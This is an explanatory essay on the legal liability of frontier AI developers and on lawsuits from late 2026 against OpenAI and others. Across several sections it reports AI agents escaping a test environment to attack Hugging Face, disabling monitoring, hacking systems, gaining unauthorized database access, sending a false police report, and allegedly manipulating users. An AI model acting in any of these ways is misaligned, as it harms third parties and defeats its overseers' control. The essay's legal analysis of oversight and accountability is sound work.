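Shareholders can already sue directors who ignore a danger to their company. Under a 1996 Delaware decision known as *Caremark*, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any money they win goes to the company.

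Boeing is the best-known example. Two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for airplane safety, that the board had not regularly discussed it, and that managers had no set way to bring safety problems to the directors. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed the case to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

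OpenAI's main company and Anthropic are Delaware corporations whose boards have safety committees, which Boeing's board allegedly lacked. Their directors are therefore more exposed to a claim that they ignored warnings than to a claim that they failed to set up oversight. After the summer of 2026, a director of any frontier developer would struggle to claim ignorance of the risk that agents could break out of a test. Shareholders would still have to prove bad faith, so directors who asked questions and then made a poor decision would probably win. SpaceX's directors are better protected because it is a Texas company, and Texas lets companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% of the stock for bringing such lawsuits.

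The *Caremark* duty also has a limit similar to judgment-proofness. The duty protects the company from losses, and the company can't lose more than it is worth. A board could therefore do its duty to shareholders and still impose an enormous risk on everyone else.

Criminal law can place a duty to the public on an individual executive. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with rats in one of its warehouses, who had been fined $250. Prosecutors didn't have to prove that he meant to break food safety law, only that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. A similar rule for AI could make the executive who approves a release or a dangerous test liable, and forbid the company to reimburse the penalty.

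If the law made one officer personally liable for safety, executives might give that title to someone else. A safety officer who can only advise would be a convenient scapegoat, and good candidates would refuse the job. The duty should therefore fall on whoever can stop the work, which at OpenAI is usually Sam Altman.

### Bills that would limit liability

Some legislators want developers to face less liability. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes made by doctors and other professionals who use their models. To qualify, developers would have to publish technical details about their models, and they would lose the protection if they were reckless. Lummis argued that professionals should remain responsible for the advice they give. Her argument is reasonable when a doctor misuses a chatbot,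 but it barely applies when an AI agent attacks third parties.

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded a frontier developer from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety documents. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI said such approaches reduced the risk of serious harm and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. That July, Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

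A limit on liability can be part of a fair exchange. Congress limited reactor owners' liability in 1957 but required them to carry insurance so that victims could count on some compensation. In exchange for its liability shield, SB 3444 mainly required paperwork from developers. A merely careless company with the shield would have nothing at stake in court, so the $4 billion precaution in the example would save it nothing instead of $2 billion.

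In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over defective AI systems under federal product liability law.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI and its foundation in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment and lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew were dangerous, broke its internal policies, and misled the public about its safeguards.

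California's attorney general is suing OpenAI for public nuisance and under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) says the state is seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties, which go to the government and don't depend on anyone's losses.

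The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the state's nuisance statute but doesn't mention SB 53. One likely reason is that state officials had said in August that the Hugging Face attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A violation of SB 53 could still support the Unfair Competition Law claim, because a company that breaks almost any other law in the course of business also violates the Unfair Competition Law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), a watchdog group had already accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied it.

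The older law may also cost OpenAI more. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading statement separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation. A penalty of that size would still be less than three days of OpenAI's revenue, so the order to change its practices matters more than the money.

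The nuisance claim may depend on what OpenAI has done since July. Its lawyers can argue that the company has paused work, added monitors and cut training off from the internet, so there is nothing left for a judge to stop. Bonta can reply that an agent escaped again in September, after OpenAI had announced stronger isolation. A judge who sided with Bonta would then have the harder job of writing an order that specifies how to test a frontier model safely.

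### The subpoena dispute

California Attorney General Bonta had been trying to get information from OpenAI for weeks before he sued. At the end of September, his office served the company with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for evidence (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He asked for details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and other developers around the same time.

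Bonta alleges that OpenAI gave him little beyond what it had already published. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes this as an accusation of obstruction. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively and would continue to share information, but his statement did not explain what it had withheld or why. A company can have legitimate reasons to resist a subpoena, such as keeping legal advice or unfixed security flaws confidential, and a judge could have decided whether those reasons applied.

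If a judge allows the lawsuit to proceed, Bonta's lawyers can demand internal messages and question OpenAI's staff under oath. They could ask the on-call employees why they advised on June 27 that the test could continue, a question the outside investigators had no mandate to pursue. A settlement could end the case before anyone testifies.

### The suit to freeze development

Four nonprofits made much broader demands on November 12, when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit in the same court. A former attorney general of New Jersey represents the plaintiffs, which are Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI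 from conducting or directing research into such systems on its own.

The nonprofits base much of their case on statements by the defendants' own executives. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* quotes Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would probably end the world, Dario Amodei's 25% estimate, and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The nonprofits write of the companies' warnings in general, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

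These quotations make it hard for the companies to argue that the danger is imaginary. They also show that executives foresaw it, which a plaintiff in a negligence case would need to prove. But foreseeing a risk isn't illegal, and surgeons and airlines also describe grave risks while lawfully continuing their work. The nonprofits must still show that building more capable AI is an unlawful or unfair business practice.

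To support its argument, the complaint alleges that AI agents have already tried to hack a university library, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government health database, and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are far smaller than the catastrophes the suit aims to prevent, but they show that companies sometimes lose control of their agents.

The nonprofits also have to show that they are entitled to sue, because the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs, though not Bonta, to have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can qualify if it had to spend resources responding to the challenged practice, which may help them. Even if they are entitled to sue, a state judge may be reluctant to halt a national industry while Congress is considering its own laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,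 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) noted the day after the filing that no defendant had responded in court.

### The suit over slowing down

On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX in federal court in Northern California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to restrain competition when their leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown on September 12, and that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

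The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies control safety through private agreements, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The defendants did not immediately respond to the Associated Press.

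The weak point in the plaintiffs' case is the alleged agreement. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day haven't obviously promised each other anything, and none of them said when or by how much they would slow down. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, though, good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that banning competitive bids would protect the public from unsafe buildings, because antitrust law doesn't let competitors restrict competition on the grounds that competition itself is dangerous.

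Amodei foresaw this antitrust problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. He is probably right about sharing test methods or warning rivals of a flaw, which don't reduce what customers can buy. A joint promise to delay the next generation of models carries much more legal risk. Antitrust law allows triple damages, so a company that fears them now has a defensible legal reason to refuse such a promise, in addition to its commercial reasons.

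| Case | Claims | What the plaintiffs could win | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California v. OpenAI, November 16 | Unfair competition; public nuisance | An order to change practices, civil penalties, surrender of profits | Pending, with no reported ruling |
| Four nonprofits v. five developers, November 12 | Unfair competition | A freeze on more capable systems and on autonomous AI research | Pending, with no reported ruling |
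| Subscribers v. four developers, September 18 | Illegal agreement to slow development | Antitrust law allows triple damages and an injunction | Pending, with no reported ruling |

### Whether a safety team helps or hurts in court

A safety team's work can help a developer defend itself against lawsuits. Pusateri's response to the California suit relied on the investigations and new safeguards that followed the July attack. In a negligence case, tests, monitors and pauses would help a developer show that it took reasonable care.

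Bonta uses the same kind of work against the company, citing OpenAI's disclosure that its agents could disable monitoring and a report by its researchers that more capable models are harder to supervise. Plaintiffs in earlier cases did the same. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes claims that the company released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative. An executive who tells the public that a safety team is working on a danger also admits that the company knows about it.

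A company that knows about a risk and fails to address it can be found reckless rather than careless, and may then owe punitive damages. The Ford Pinto is the classic example. Ford's own crash tests had shown that the car's fuel tank was vulnerable, and in 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy burned in a collision. The judge reduced this to $3.5 million. If Ford had fixed the tank before selling the car, the tests would have been evidence of care.

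A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company not to look for problems, or to keep the results out of writing. American courts offer some protection to companies that fix problems, since they generally won't accept a safety improvement made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. OpenAI's new monitors therefore shouldn't count as such proof, but the rule doesn't protect the warnings its staff received in June. Deliberate ignorance carries legal risks too, because failing to test a dangerous system can itself be negligent, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risks.

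Legislators could further reduce the legal risk of writing candidly about safety problems. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals share confidential analyses of medical errors without having to give them to plaintiffs, who can still obtain the patient's medical records. A similar law for AI could protect researchers' opinions about what went wrong while still letting courts obtain test logs, alerts and records of release decisions. Any broader protection could let a company conceal its worst decisions by labeling them safety research.

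Pusateri also said that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. Common practice is relevant to negligence, but it isn't a complete defense. In a 1932 case, tugboats lost two barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried reliable radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. According to Johnson, METR told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. A court could likewise decide that all of these companies should have done more.

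Whether the evidence helps or hurts a developer in court will depend largely on what managers did with it. OpenAI's two pauses look like evidence of care, because the company gave up valuable work after its staff found a danger. The June 27 advice looks much more like evidence that OpenAI knew of a danger, unless it can give a good reason for letting the test continue.
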